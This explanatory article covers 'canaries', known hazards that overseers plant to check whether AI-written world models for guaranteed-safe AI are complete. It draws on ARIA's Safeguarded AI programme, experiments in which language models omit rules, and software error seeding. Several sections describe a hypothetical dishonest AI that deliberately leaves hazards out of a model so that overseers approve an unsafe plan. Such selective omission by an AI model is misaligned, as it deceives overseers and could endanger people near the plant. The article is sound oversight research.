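# Planting known hazards to detect deliberate omissions in AI-built world models

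## Why an AI-built world model may leave out hazards

Planting known hazards is a proposed way to check a world model that an AI has written and that people can't check in full. A world model is a mathematical or executable description of how an AI system's actions change its surroundings. Engineers would use it to decide whether those actions are safe, so every later check can miss a hazard that the model leaves out. If the AI writing the model might be careless or dishonest, the people in charge can hide a few hazards in the task whose behaviour they already know, then look for them in the finished model. The idea is easiest to understand in the context of guaranteed safe AI, a research agenda that relies heavily on world models.

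### What a proof about a world model covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out an agenda for giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee, ideally a proof, rather than relying on testing. A team that tries to provoke bad behaviour from an AI may fail to find it. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. The proposed guarantee relies on three parts. The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification inside the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can audit.

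One of their examples is the screening of DNA orders. The specification requires a laboratory to refuse to synthesise sequences that could help produce a pathogen or a toxin, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. If the model lacks one mechanism by which a molecule makes people ill, the verifier will pass sequences that work through that mechanism, even though it has made no error.

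In the formal definition, a policy is a rule that turns past observations and actions into the next action. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification gives every pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The guarantee holds if the result falls in a permitted range. The verifier therefore checks the policy against the model, not the real world. If no state in the model contains an explosion, every policy passes a rule against explosions, including one that reliably causes them in the real world.

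Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this and address it in the definition. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate them conservatively, which means allowing for more than can really happen so that the truth lies within what the model allows. If engineers aren't sure whether a valve closes in two seconds or five, the model can allow anything from one to ten, and the policy has to be safe across the whole range. How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on where the AI will work, and it doesn't have to be a complete model of the world.

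The valve trick uses a generous range to cover doubt about something the model already contains, but it doesn't help with a chemical reaction the model lacks. Engineers could add a catch-all term, such as an unexplained heat source of up to a set number of kilowatts, but someone has to choose its size. If the term is too small, the real hazard exceeds it, and if it is too large, no policy ever passes. One commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the hope for useful over-approximations "risible". That seems too harsh for narrow machinery, where engineers have written adequate models by hand, but much fairer for anything involving an economy or a crowd.

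Dalrymple and colleagues also give a way to calculate how far an imperfect model can be trusted. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification over n steps in the model, then the policy should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that is about 99% if ε is one in 100,000 and about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Engineers who estimate ε from ordinary days of operation will get a small number, but that number stops applying once the policy enters a region that the model got wrong. A policy optimised against the model is fairly likely to go there, because a region with a hazard missing from the model looks safer than it is.

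### Why frontier AI would write the models

People write world models by hand where they know or control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues give aircraft controllers, self-driving cars and epidemic simulators as examples. They doubt that writing models by hand will work for systems such as the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, and one of their suggestions is to have language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that represents its uncertainty explicitly. The AI then does most of the labour, and a person can at least read the result.

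Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges for this method. That challenge is real, but a model can predict very well on average and still lack the one process that kills somebody. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) states that one cannot infer a world model's safety from predictive accuracy alone. Besides accuracy, Dalrymple and colleagues rely on auditing. They rank world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. A program written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. Level 3 already requires a full audit by human experts in the field.

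The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple, a lead author of the 2024 paper, was its first director. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), called for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, to build the world model. Teams of humans would then have to audit the world model, because it would serve as the "root of trust" for every later certificate.

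ARIA planned to fund the necessary machine learning. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from April of that year, announced a single £18m award with four technical objectives, the first of which was "World-modelling ML". Under the plan, AI systems at or below human level would help experts write the world model. A much more advanced system, kept in a secure box because it would be unsafe to release, would search for control policies and proofs. The winning team would build both by copying mainstream frontier models and fine-tuning them for each job.

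The award never happened. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said he had thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. He thought a dedicated group had lost much of its value because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he had expected.

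If that forecast holds, the ability to write world models will come from the general-purpose systems that AI companies release. Under the old plan, it would have come from one organisation, chosen by ARIA partly for its security and governance. People who use a world model will therefore know less about the AI that wrote it, and have less say over that AI, than ARIA first intended.

In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, published version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which moves the £18m into tooling. The programme now aims to build an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, control systems and scientific models, with proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. Cybersecurity comes first, and the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight projects in that area with £22m between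 them. The plan is still for human-AI teams to write world models together, and energy grids and clinical trials remain among the possible later uses.

Ammann's working assumption is that AI agents can help a great deal "without needing to be blindly trusted", although Ammann concedes that how much they help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The assumption is sound for proofs, because a small trusted program can check a proof line by line even if its author is untrustworthy. But Ammann also observes that, as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The world model is one of those assumptions, and the proof-checker does not test it. Ammann's remedy is better auditing, with tools that bring edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions to human attention, and monitoring during operation to catch when reality departs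 from the model. A small human team would have to do all this for a much larger number of agents.

### A reactor without its runaway reaction

In a hypothetical example, a chemical reactor runs at 80 °C, and cooling water carries away the heat of the reaction. Above about 140 °C the product starts to decompose, which releases heat that speeds up the decomposition, and the temperature runs away. The safety specification is that the reactor must never pass 200 °C. An AI writes a world model that includes the main reaction, the cooling system and the pumps but omits the decomposition. The verifier proves that with a proposed controller, the temperature peaks at 160 °C even after a pump failure. The proof is correct for the model, but in the real plant the runaway could no longer be stopped at 160 °C, and the temperature would pass 200 °C.

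Suppose the AI had instead included the decomposition but given it a false starting temperature of 220 °C. The proof would come out the same, but a chemist could catch the error by checking that temperature against a data sheet. When the AI omits the decomposition, every line in the model is true. To notice the problem, the chemist has to think of the decomposition unprompted, and of every other process that belongs in the model, which is the work the AI was supposed to take over.

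Plant records offer little help in detecting the omission. If the decomposition doubles its rate with every 10 °C rise, it runs 64 times more slowly at 80 °C than at 140 °C, and a model without it may fit years of ordinary operating data almost perfectly. A preference for simple models makes the omission slightly more likely, because the incomplete model is shorter. Monitoring might catch the deviation once the reactor heats up, but that helps only if enough time and cooling remain to act on it.

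### How a hazard goes missing

The gap in the reactor model could have quite different causes. Perhaps nobody knew that the product decomposes. Even careful people miss such things. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules to copy into a model. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a software developer, describes the gap between a specification and "base level reality" as a substantial difficulty for all formal methods.

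Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that world models are imperfect by arguing that every strategy for safe AI rests on some beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes those beliefs explicit so that others can challenge them. This is a good reply, but it works less well for omissions. A regulator can dispute a stated assumption that decomposition starts at 220 °C, but if the model leaves decomposition out, the assumption that none occurs won't appear in the text unless somebody thought to write it down.

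The AI may also have failed to use information that was available. For example, the decomposition might have been in an appendix to the safety documents that the AI never read or didn't recognize as important. Language models leave rules out of the world models they write even in tests where nothing suggests bad faith. More time, better instructions and a more capable AI should all reduce this kind of failure.

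The AI may instead have known about the decomposition and left it out on purpose. Selective omission means deliberately leaving chosen hazards out of an otherwise accurate model. An AI that wants humans to approve a plan can make it look safe by leaving out the process that makes it dangerous, which is less conspicuous than arguing for the plan. In the 2025 design, such an omission could have benefited the AI that proposed the policy. That AI and the one that helped write the world model would both have descended from frontier models, perhaps from the same one. Selective omission is not yet a documented habit of systems that write world models. But greater capability would increase the risk, because a more capable AI would know more hazards and have a better idea of which ones a reviewer is likely to remember.

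The three cases look identical in the world model, because each omits the decomposition, but they call for different remedies. If nobody knows about the hazard, the options are wide safety margins, monitoring and more research, and pressuring the AI will not help. In the other two cases, the missing knowledge exists somewhere, so the people in charge can try to obtain it.

For models at level 2, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar test with a known answer: checking whether a machine-learned model gives enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. This test is weak against a dishonest AI, which has probably read the same literature and can be careful about exactly those parts.

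The builder is the AI that writes the world model, and the overseer is the people and trusted tools that decide whether to accept it. A canary is a hazard, or some other piece of dynamics, that the overseer places in the modelling task. The overseer knows its true behaviour and doesn't tell the builder that it is a test. In the reactor case, the overseer might add a cleaning agent to the plant, establish in the laboratory how it reacts with the catalyst, and scatter the evidence for that reaction through the documents the builder receives. Making the hazard findable without making it recognisable as a test is a separate design problem. If the finished model lacks the reaction, the overseer knows that the model is incomplete, without having to think of every hazard in the plant. No published experiment seems to have tried this on an untrusted builder of world models, so the case for it has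 to rely on related practices and calculation.

Canaries differ from honeypots, which are more familiar in AI safety. A canary tests whether the work is complete, while a honeypot is a planted opportunity to misbehave, such as a password file that an AI agent has no reason to open. The overseer watches whether the AI takes that opportunity. A well-meaning builder with modest skill will leave the password file alone but may still miss the cleaning agent. A dishonest builder might also leave the file alone, model the cleaning agent correctly, and leave out the decomposition.

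## Missing rules in world models written by language models

In the experiments closest to the reactor example, researchers checked whether language models leave rules out of the world models they write. These omissions were not deliberate, because no model had a reason to hide a rule, and in the main experiments the written instructions left the rule out too. The results still matter for canaries, because an overseer who finds a canary missing needs to know how often a builder doing its best would miss it. A builder's honest miss rate is the share of hazards it fails to capture when it is doing its best.

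Much of the evidence comes from two preprints by one researcher, Aguilar Martín. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) studied games, and its companion, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), moved on to simulated carts and pendulums. Both used small environments, several of which Aguilar Martín designed to provoke the failure. They show that the failure can happen and why, but not how often it would happen in a real plant.

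### How code world models work

A code world model is a program that contains the rules of an environment. To get one for a board game, a researcher gives a language model a written description of the rules and recordings of some games, and asks for a Python module with a fixed set of functions. These return the legal moves in a position, the position after a move, whether the game has ended, and who won. A planner then uses the program to search for good moves. In the game study, the planner is Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out hundreds of possible continuations before each move, mostly the promising ones. It never consults the real game while it searches, so it can't account for a rule that the program lacks.

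The program must pass an acceptance test before the planner can use it. The usual test takes games between players who move at random and checks that the program reproduces every step. If the program gets any step wrong, the language model receives an error message and tries again, up to a set number of times.

Planning with a program written by a language model works well for small games with complete rules. In Connect Four, a planner using a program written by GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, won 29 games to 1 against the same model choosing moves directly. All the model calls in the study cost about $2. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín compared the program with the real rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play.

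### A rule that random play rarely triggers

To make the acceptance test fail, Aguilar Martín needed a rule that random players almost never trigger but good players often do. None of the rules tried in Connect Four qualified, because random players also reached by chance anything important that a planner could force. A chess variant on a five-by-five board worked better. Each side wins by capturing the other's general. Under the extra rule, if both generals survive for 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides about 2.5% of random games. It comes into play in between a quarter and a half of games between competent players, depending on which of the preprint's measurements one uses.

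A model without this rule treats those long games as draws. If the rule decides no game in the sample, the model passes with 100% accuracy. To measure how the missing rule affects play, Aguilar Martín set a planner that lacked the rule against one that had it. The planner without the rule won 0.404 of its games, counting a draw as half a win. When both planners had the rule, the figure was 0.495. Each figure comes from 2,400 games, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

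The model in that comparison was a hand-written stand-in, which isolates the effect of the one rule. Programs written by a language model did worse. GPT-5.4-mini received the rules without the tiebreak 20 times, each time with a new sample of games. Nine of the 20 programs passed the test, but planners using them won only 0.345 of their games, probably because the programs had other small flaws too. The tiebreak had decided no games in the samples for those nine programs. It had decided at least one game in the samples for ten others, all of which failed, as they should. The last program failed for an unrelated reason. When the instructions included the tiebreak, all 20 programs passed, and planners using them played almost as well as planners with the real rules.

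Average accuracy did not reveal this. The model without the rule was right in at least 98% of the positions its own planner visited, and most of those positions had little effect on who won. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues make the related point that the planner's search determines which parts of a learned world model matter most.

### The odds of missing a rare event

A random test needs enough runs to make missing a hazard unlikely. If each run independently triggers the hazard with probability r, then N runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. With r = 0.01 and N = 200, that probability is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, even though 200 runs would trigger the hazard twice on average.

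| Chance that one run triggers the hazard | All 40 runs miss it | All 200 runs miss it | All 2,000 runs miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.5% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 13% | below 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 82% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.6% | 98% | 82% |

A tester needs about 3/r runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the hazard at least once, which is 299 runs for a one-in-100 event and about 30,000 for a one-in-10,000 event. In the chess variant, r is about 0.025 and a sample has about 40 games, so 36% of samples should miss the rule, or about seven of the 20 samples above. Ten missed it, which is within ordinary chance.

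Only new runs count towards N. Checking a revised program against the same 40 recordings cannot reveal a rule that was absent from them. Aguilar Martín shows that a separate acceptance sample helps. If a program lacks the rule whenever its training sample does, the chance that the rule is absent from both samples is (1 − r) raised to the sum of their sizes. Another 40 games would cut that chance from 36% to about 13%.

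If an overseer freezes the program and then tests it on N new random runs without finding an error, they can be 95% confident that the chance of another random run exposing an error is at most about 3/N, or 1.5% for 200 runs. This bound covers only random runs, and the planner doesn't act at random. Aguilar Martín varied the game length at which the tiebreak applies and measured how often random and competent games reached it. As the limit rose from 30 to 100 moves, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of competent games stayed between 18% and 28% with no clear trend. Raising the limit therefore made a missing tiebreak rule much harder to catch with random tests, although the rule was no less important in competent play.

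Aguilar Martín therefore multiplies the loss from lacking the rule by the chance that the test fails to detect that it is missing. For the chess variant, this gives 0.091 × 0.36, an expected loss of about 0.03 wins per game, which seems tolerable in a game. If the missing rule were the runaway reaction from the reactor example, the loss would be a destroyed plant, and even a small chance of failing to detect the gap would matter.

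### One game from a trusted planner

An overseer who knows about a hazard doesn't have to wait for random runs to find it. Beacon, a separate game that Aguilar Martín invented for the study, shows how much difference this makes. Two players each receive a hidden type, 0 or 1, and alternate turns until each has taken eight. Every turn offers two moves, and which one is safe depends on the mover's type and how many turns that player has taken. The other move loses at once. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type, which a single observed move is enough to reveal.

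Players who know the pattern always reach the final round. Two random players have to guess right 16 times between them to reach the final round, which happens about once in 65,000 games. A world model for Beacon needs a function that works out the opponent's possible types from the moves so far. Aguilar Martín hand-wrote a faulty version of this function that is correct until the final round and then swaps the two types.

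A test of 2,000 random games has a 97% chance of never reaching the final round. The actual test made 8,156 comparisons, found no mismatch, and accepted the faulty function. A planner using the faulty function lost all 1,200 games against a planner with the correct function. Two planners with the correct function would have drawn every game.

Aguilar Martín then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game from a trusted planner that used the true rules. That game reached the final round, where the test found four mismatches and rejected the function. The value of r was about one in 65,000 for a random game and 1 for the trusted planner.

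The single game worked because the tester could reach the states that mattered and knew the right answer there. The faulty model also didn't affect which states the test visited, so it couldn't divert the test from its own error. This independence would be even more valuable if the builder were dishonest. A canary gives the overseer the same advantages. In the reactor example, the overseer knows that the cleaning agent reacts with the catalyst, so instead of relying on a random run to combine them, a test can put the two together in the model and compare the result with the laboratory measurement.

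Canaries are weaker than this check in that a plant overseer knows the true rules only for the canaries, while the tester in Beacon had the complete true rules. The trusted game in Beacon could therefore have exposed any fault it ran into. The overseer's test on the cleaning agent will reliably show whether that reaction is in the model, but it won't directly show whether the decomposition is there. Beacon also doesn't measure how often language models make such mistakes, because a person built the faulty function to fail in exactly this place.

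Aguilar Martín also found the fault without a trusted planner, using a program that explored the true game's deepest positions first and needed only 17 positions. Beacon makes this unusually easy because every unsafe move ends the game, leaving a single path to follow. In most games the number of paths grows exponentially, and a search that stops early without finding an error gives little evidence that the world model is correct.

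A targeted test also has to call the right part of the model. In another experiment, Aguilar Martín asked GPT-5.4 for a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square, but left that rule out of the instructions. The resulting program scored 100% on predicting the next position, but its function for what a player can see was right only 2% of the time. The acceptance test never called that function. An overseer could make the same mistake with a reactor model by testing all its chemistry without checking which temperatures the operators can read.

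### When the evidence is there but the builder can't use it

In the cases so far, the language model lacked the rule because neither its instructions nor its sample contained it. In the chess variant, providing more examples did not fix this. Aguilar Martín gave two sizes of GPT-5.4 the incomplete rules and between 40 and 200 games, with new games at every revision. All 120 resulting programs lacked the tiebreak. With 200 games, the rule was almost certain to appear in the data, and mismatches with the data kept all of the larger model's programs from passing.

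The experiment's error messages were part of the problem. They were cut short and never showed the correct result, so the models had seldom seen the evidence in readable form. Aguilar Martín repaired the messages and ran 12 more attempts, but all 12 programs still lacked the rule. In nine of them, the model fixed everything else and stalled at about 99.9% accuracy.

A smaller trial with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet suggests why. The model identified the long games that its program got wrong, but concluded that calling them draws "already matched the specification". The instructions gave no hint that they were incomplete, so Claude reasonably followed them despite a few odd results. When Aguilar Martín added the missing rule to the instructions, GPT-5.4-mini coded it correctly on the first attempt. The preprint calls this behaviour translation rather than inference, because the models turned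 written rules into code but didn't work out an unwritten rule from examples. More capable models may do better, a possibility the preprint leaves open.

A builder will therefore probably find a canary reaction much easier to include if a safety document describes it than if it appears only as a pattern in temperature logs. If the documents don't mention the reaction but the logs show it, an honest builder may follow the documents and leave it out.

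The control study shows that language models can infer some rules from data. In its simplest environment, a cart moves along a track with a small reward to the left and a large one to the right, behind a wall. A planner whose model lacks the wall drives right and stays pinned against it for the rest of the episode instead of going left to collect the small reward. A pendulum with a hard stop works similarly. The instructions mentioned neither barrier, so the language model had to infer both from recorded runs.

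In 111 draws, the sample contained at least one contact with the barrier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.x models wrote the exact rule in 105 of them. In this setting, the risk of a missing rule came almost entirely from samples with no contact. Aguilar Martín reports that GPT-5.x was the only one of three model families to infer the barriers this well, though the trials of the other families were small. A few programs also contained an invented barrier that nothing in their samples could refute.

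Results were different in the two-dimensional patch field, where a moving object freezes when it tries to enter certain patches. None of the 156 draws that contained evidence of a patch produced the correct region. Replacing the disc-shaped patch with a square one didn't help, and neither did extra guidance with three times the budget or a second model family. Most often, the models wrote a threshold on one coordinate, as if the patch were another wall. Planners with no knowledge of the patches did worse than random movement in all 100 paired comparisons.

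Weak evidence explains only part of this. In the basic setup, the data narrowed the disc's position and size to a small range in just six of 20 sets of samples, even for someone who already knew it was a disc. But when Aguilar Martín widened the coverage until a three-line least-squares fit, a standard way of fitting a curve to data, recovered the disc from every sample, the language model still recovered it from none. The model worked out the one missing number in all 20 attempts when the instructions gave the shape and location, but it never succeeded when they gave only the shape, because it couldn't find where the rule applied.

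A canary can therefore be too hard for an honest builder. Suppose the cleaning agent reacts with the catalyst only within certain ranges of temperature and concentration, and the only evidence is in scattered log entries. A builder doing its best might write a simple temperature limit or miss the reaction. An overseer would be wrong to take either as a sign of deliberate underperformance. Having many data points is little reassurance, because the patch-field samples could contain enough information for a simple statistical fit and still be too hard for the language model.

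It would make sense to test each kind of canary on a builder that the overseer has more reason to trust, using the same documents. If that builder regularly misses a canary, the canary's absence from the untrusted builder's model shows that the model is incomplete, but very little about the builder's honesty. A canary can also be too easy. Almost any builder would include one that appears in the first paragraph of the instructions, so passing that test would show little about hazards whose evidence is spread over several appendices.

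The patch field also gives a reason to score canaries by what the model predicts. An object freezes before it enters a patch, so no run ever reaches the inside. A program can be wrong about what would happen there and still match every possible run, and Aguilar Martín proves that such an error can't mislead the planner. An overseer who checks the code for the expected rule could therefore reject a model that behaves correctly.

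### Good runs, poor coverage and invented rules

A model can also do well on complete runs without containing any of the rules. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues simulated a software team with a backlog, technical debt and bugs. One rule adds a bug for every four units of debt. As a baseline, they built a memoriser that stores 10,000 recorded steps and predicts each new step by returning the outcome of the most similar stored one. It reproduced all eight test runs exactly but scored 30% on probes designed to exercise every branch of the rules.

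The memoriser's score shows that an overseer can watch a model get every step of several runs right and still have no good reason to believe that it covers the rules. The runs and the training data came from the same kind of behaviour, which rarely entered the difficult branches. A canary test is closer to the probes, since the overseer chooses a particular branch and checks the answer there. No language model wrote the memoriser, so its score does not estimate how often AI-written programs fail.

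Schwoebel and colleagues also compared giving a model written rules with giving it recordings, and their results agree with those from the chess variant. A language model given the rules as text wrote a program that got every probe right. The same model scored 43% when it had only recordings, and a larger coding model scored 33%, although it reproduced about 90% of the steps it had seen. They attribute the low scores to the data, because random behaviour seldom builds up enough debt to reveal the rule about bugs.

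They then tested a remedy in which a search program chose its own actions to distinguish between 108 candidate rules. It identified the correct rule after about 11 steps on average. Passive observation took about 15 steps and never identified the rule in two of the five cases. This suggests that an honest builder would miss fewer hazards if it could request experiments instead of working from a fixed set of logs. The remedy is only a proof of concept, because the correct rule was always on the list of candidates. Schwoebel works for Quome, a company whose software the paper promotes, although the comparison with the memoriser reflects poorly on the usual way of testing such software.

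Generated world models can also have the opposite fault and contain rules that the environment lacks. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to write world models for nine simple games and compared them with reference versions. Of 135 generated world models, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The researchers measured how much of the reference each world model reproduced and how much of each world model was supported by the reference. The second figure was lower for all five language models, so they added structure more than they omitted it. In one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bids that the instructions had ruled out, and the resulting world model had 101 states.

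Omissions may still have been common, because the generated models reproduced on average only 31% to 56% of the reference structure, depending on the language model. Some of that shortfall is harmless, because the score also penalises reasonable choices such as splitting one state into two. Djaffal and colleagues found the reverse pattern in open-ended situations, such as sharing scarce resources among several people, where four of the five language models mostly left expected structure out. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers drew up the list of reference criteria themselves. But a chemical plant is probably more like these situations than like a small game, because nobody gives the builder a complete list of what belongs in the model.

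Canaries could also mislead if the builder adds rules that aren't real. A builder that included a reaction between every pair of chemicals on the site would catch the cleaning agent without understanding any of the evidence. Its model might also be useless, since a controller that had to avoid dozens of imaginary reactions might never be able to run the plant. The overseer should therefore check some harmless combinations too, to see whether the model invents hazards.

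Chance also affects what a world model contains. Djaffal and colleagues sent each request three times with identical wording and the randomness setting at zero. Only 15 of the 45 combinations of language model and game produced three equivalent world models. A canary missing from one world model might well appear in the next, even if the builder, the documents and the instructions stay the same. Asking for several versions would help the overseer tell whether the builder missed a hazard by chance or consistently fails to capture it.

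## Seeded errors and mutation testing in software

Software engineers have planted errors in programs since the early 1970s, usually to find out how good their testing is. Some have checked whether planted errors resemble the ones programmers make by accident. The same question arises for canaries, because a builder's performance on planted hazards is informative only if it predicts performance on real ones.

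### Estimating how many errors remain

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed error seeding in a 1972 technical report. In *Software Quality*, Pfleeger (1998) describes how one member of the test team inserts a known number of errors into a program, and the other members then find as many errors as they can. The share of planted errors they find indicates how thorough the testing was.

Suppose the program contains S planted errors and an unknown number N of native errors that were already there. The testers find s planted errors and n native ones. If they find both kinds at the same rate, n/N = s/S, so N = nS/s. For example, if the testers find 40 of 50 planted errors and 24 native ones, the estimate is 24 × 50/40 = 30 native errors, leaving six unfound.

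People had long used the same idea to count animals. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, compares planted errors to tagged fish. Biologists catch some fish, tag them, put them back and then take a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has tags, the tagged fish probably make up about a fifth of the population. In the report's mathematical version, a person draws balls from an urn, where red balls are planted errors and white balls are native ones. The person is blindfolded so that a ball's colour doesn't affect its chance of being drawn.

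Even when testers work blind, chance has a large effect on the estimates. In one of the report's examples, there are 25 known errors and a tester finds 25 errors, four of them known. The estimated total is 156, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 88 to 328. In the example with 50 planted errors, finding 40 of them is compatible with a true detection rate of about 67% to 89%, which implies that about three to 12 native errors remain. That range doesn't account for chance in finding the native errors themselves.

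Planted errors that testers miss remain in the program. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of course notes from Simon Fraser University, includes a worked problem in which testers find 73 of 100 planted errors and 219 native ones. The estimate is 300 native errors, which leaves 81 native errors and 27 planted ones in the program, or 108 in all. The person who planted the errors can remove them. An overseer who invents a reaction for a reactor model would likewise have to remove it before engineers use the model to run the real plant.

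### When native errors are harder to find

Now suppose that native errors are half as easy to find as planted ones. The testers still find 40 of the 50 planted errors, or 80%, but only 40% of the native errors. The 24 native errors they found then imply a total of about 60, so 36 remain instead of the six estimated by assuming that testers find both kinds at the same rate. The test results can't show that this assumption is wrong, because the testers find 40 planted errors and 24 native errors in either case.

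| Ease of finding a native error, relative to a planted one | Native errors in total | Native errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Equally easy | 30 | 6 |
| Three-quarters as easy | 40 | 16 |
| Half as easy | 60 | 36 |
| A quarter as easy | 120 | 96 |

The 1977 report concedes that the assumption that all errors are equally hard to find "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland", since some errors turn up quickly for anyone and others are consistently hard to find. One response is to sort errors by difficulty. In an example with 2,000 errors, 1,200 are easy, 600 are medium and 200 are hard. A tester finds 480 easy errors, 100 medium ones and no hard ones. If the tester finds known errors of each type at the same rates, the simple formula gives a total of about 1,700 when the known errors include too many easy ones (400 easy, 60 medium and 40 hard). It gives exactly 2,000 when their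 mix matches the program's (60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard), even though the tester found no hard errors.

Planted errors therefore don't have to be identical to native ones, as long as the overall mix is right. But nobody knows the right mix without knowing the native errors. Pfleeger suggests using records from similar past projects, but warns that projects that seem similar can differ in unexpected ways. For a chemical plant, an overseer could base canaries on accident reports from other plants. That would help with familiar kinds of hazard but do little for a new process.

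Another option is to have two teams test the program independently, without planting any errors. In Pfleeger's example, one team finds 25 errors, the other finds 30, and 15 errors are on both lists. Since the first team found half of the second team's errors, it presumably finds half of all errors, which makes the total 50. The teams have found 40 between them, so ten remain. But this method also fails if some errors are hard for everyone to find, because those errors will be missing from both lists and the estimate will be too low. If the teams work in very different ways, their lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

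An overseer could apply this method to two builders and compare the hazards listed in their world models. But if both builders are copies of the same language model, they would probably overlook many of the same hazards, so a large overlap between their lists would be poor evidence that both are complete.

Pfleeger also gives a formula for the case in which testers find every planted error and no native ones. With S planted errors, the confidence that the program has no native errors is S/(S + 1), which is 91% for ten planted errors and 98% for 49. Pfleeger mistakenly interprets this as the probability that the program is free of errors. Suppose one native error remains and is exactly as hard to find as each of the ten planted ones. There is a 1 in 11 chance that the testers will find all ten planted errors first and stop before they reach it. The missing 9% is therefore the chance that a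 program with one native error passes. The chance that a passing program contains an error also depends on how common errors are. If nine programs in ten have one native error and the rest have none, about 45% of the programs that pass still contain an error.

### A test with 408 faulty programs

Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, tested the assumptions behind error seeding. (Paul Ammann is not the Ammann who directs Safeguarded AI.) They started with 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job, and made 408 faulty versions, each with one planted error. They measured how hard an error was to find by its mean time to failure, the average time a program runs before the error shows.

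*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, a summary of the experiment, reports that some planted errors were easy to locate and others were arbitrarily difficult, and that the same was true of the native errors. It offers this as support for the assumption that planted and native errors are about equally hard to find. That support is fairly weak, because Mills's estimate needs the average detection rates to match, and two groups of errors can cover the same range of difficulty and still have different averages.

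Errors of the same type also differed in how hard they were to find, so matching canaries to real hazards by type is not enough. For example, an honest builder is more likely to miss an unexpected reaction if it shows up only in temperature logs.

The experiment also contradicted the assumption that errors don't affect one another, because a planted error occasionally corrected a native one. For example, a planted error that subtracts one could correct a program that counts one item too many. Canaries could cause a similar problem. If an overseer invents a cleaning agent that disables the catalyst, the reactor in the altered documents may never get hot enough for the product to decompose. The builder could then have a good reason to leave out the decomposition, and the overseer would have removed the hazard that the test was supposed to protect against. According to the summary, error seeding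 can still be useful if the statistical model accounts for these results.

### Mutation testing and the coupling hypothesis

Mutation testing automates the planting of errors. A tool makes many altered copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign replaced with a minus sign or a deleted line. The tool then runs the program's tests on every mutant. A test detects a mutant if the test fails, and the percentage of mutants that a set of tests detects is its mutation score. Programmers use this score to judge the tests, while Mills wanted to estimate the number of errors left in the program.

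Simon Fraser University's notes illustrate this with a short program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets a counter to 0 and a remainder to x. While the remainder is at least y, it subtracts y from the remainder and adds 1 to the counter. In one mutant the counter starts at 1, in another the remainder starts at y, and in a third the counter goes down instead of up. A test that divides 2 by 2 misses the mutant with the wrong starting remainder, because x and y are equal. Dividing 7 by 2 catches all the mutants, so the programmer learns that the tests should include a case where x and y differ.

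*Long Term Effects of Mutation Testing* (Fraser, Ivanković and Just, 2021) points out that artificial defects can reveal gaps in a set of tests and suggest which tests to add. The more common measure is code coverage, the share of a program that the tests run. Coverage takes less work to measure, but a test can run a line without checking its result. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them and the mutation score will be too low. Swapping the two steps inside the loop of the division program produces such a mutant.

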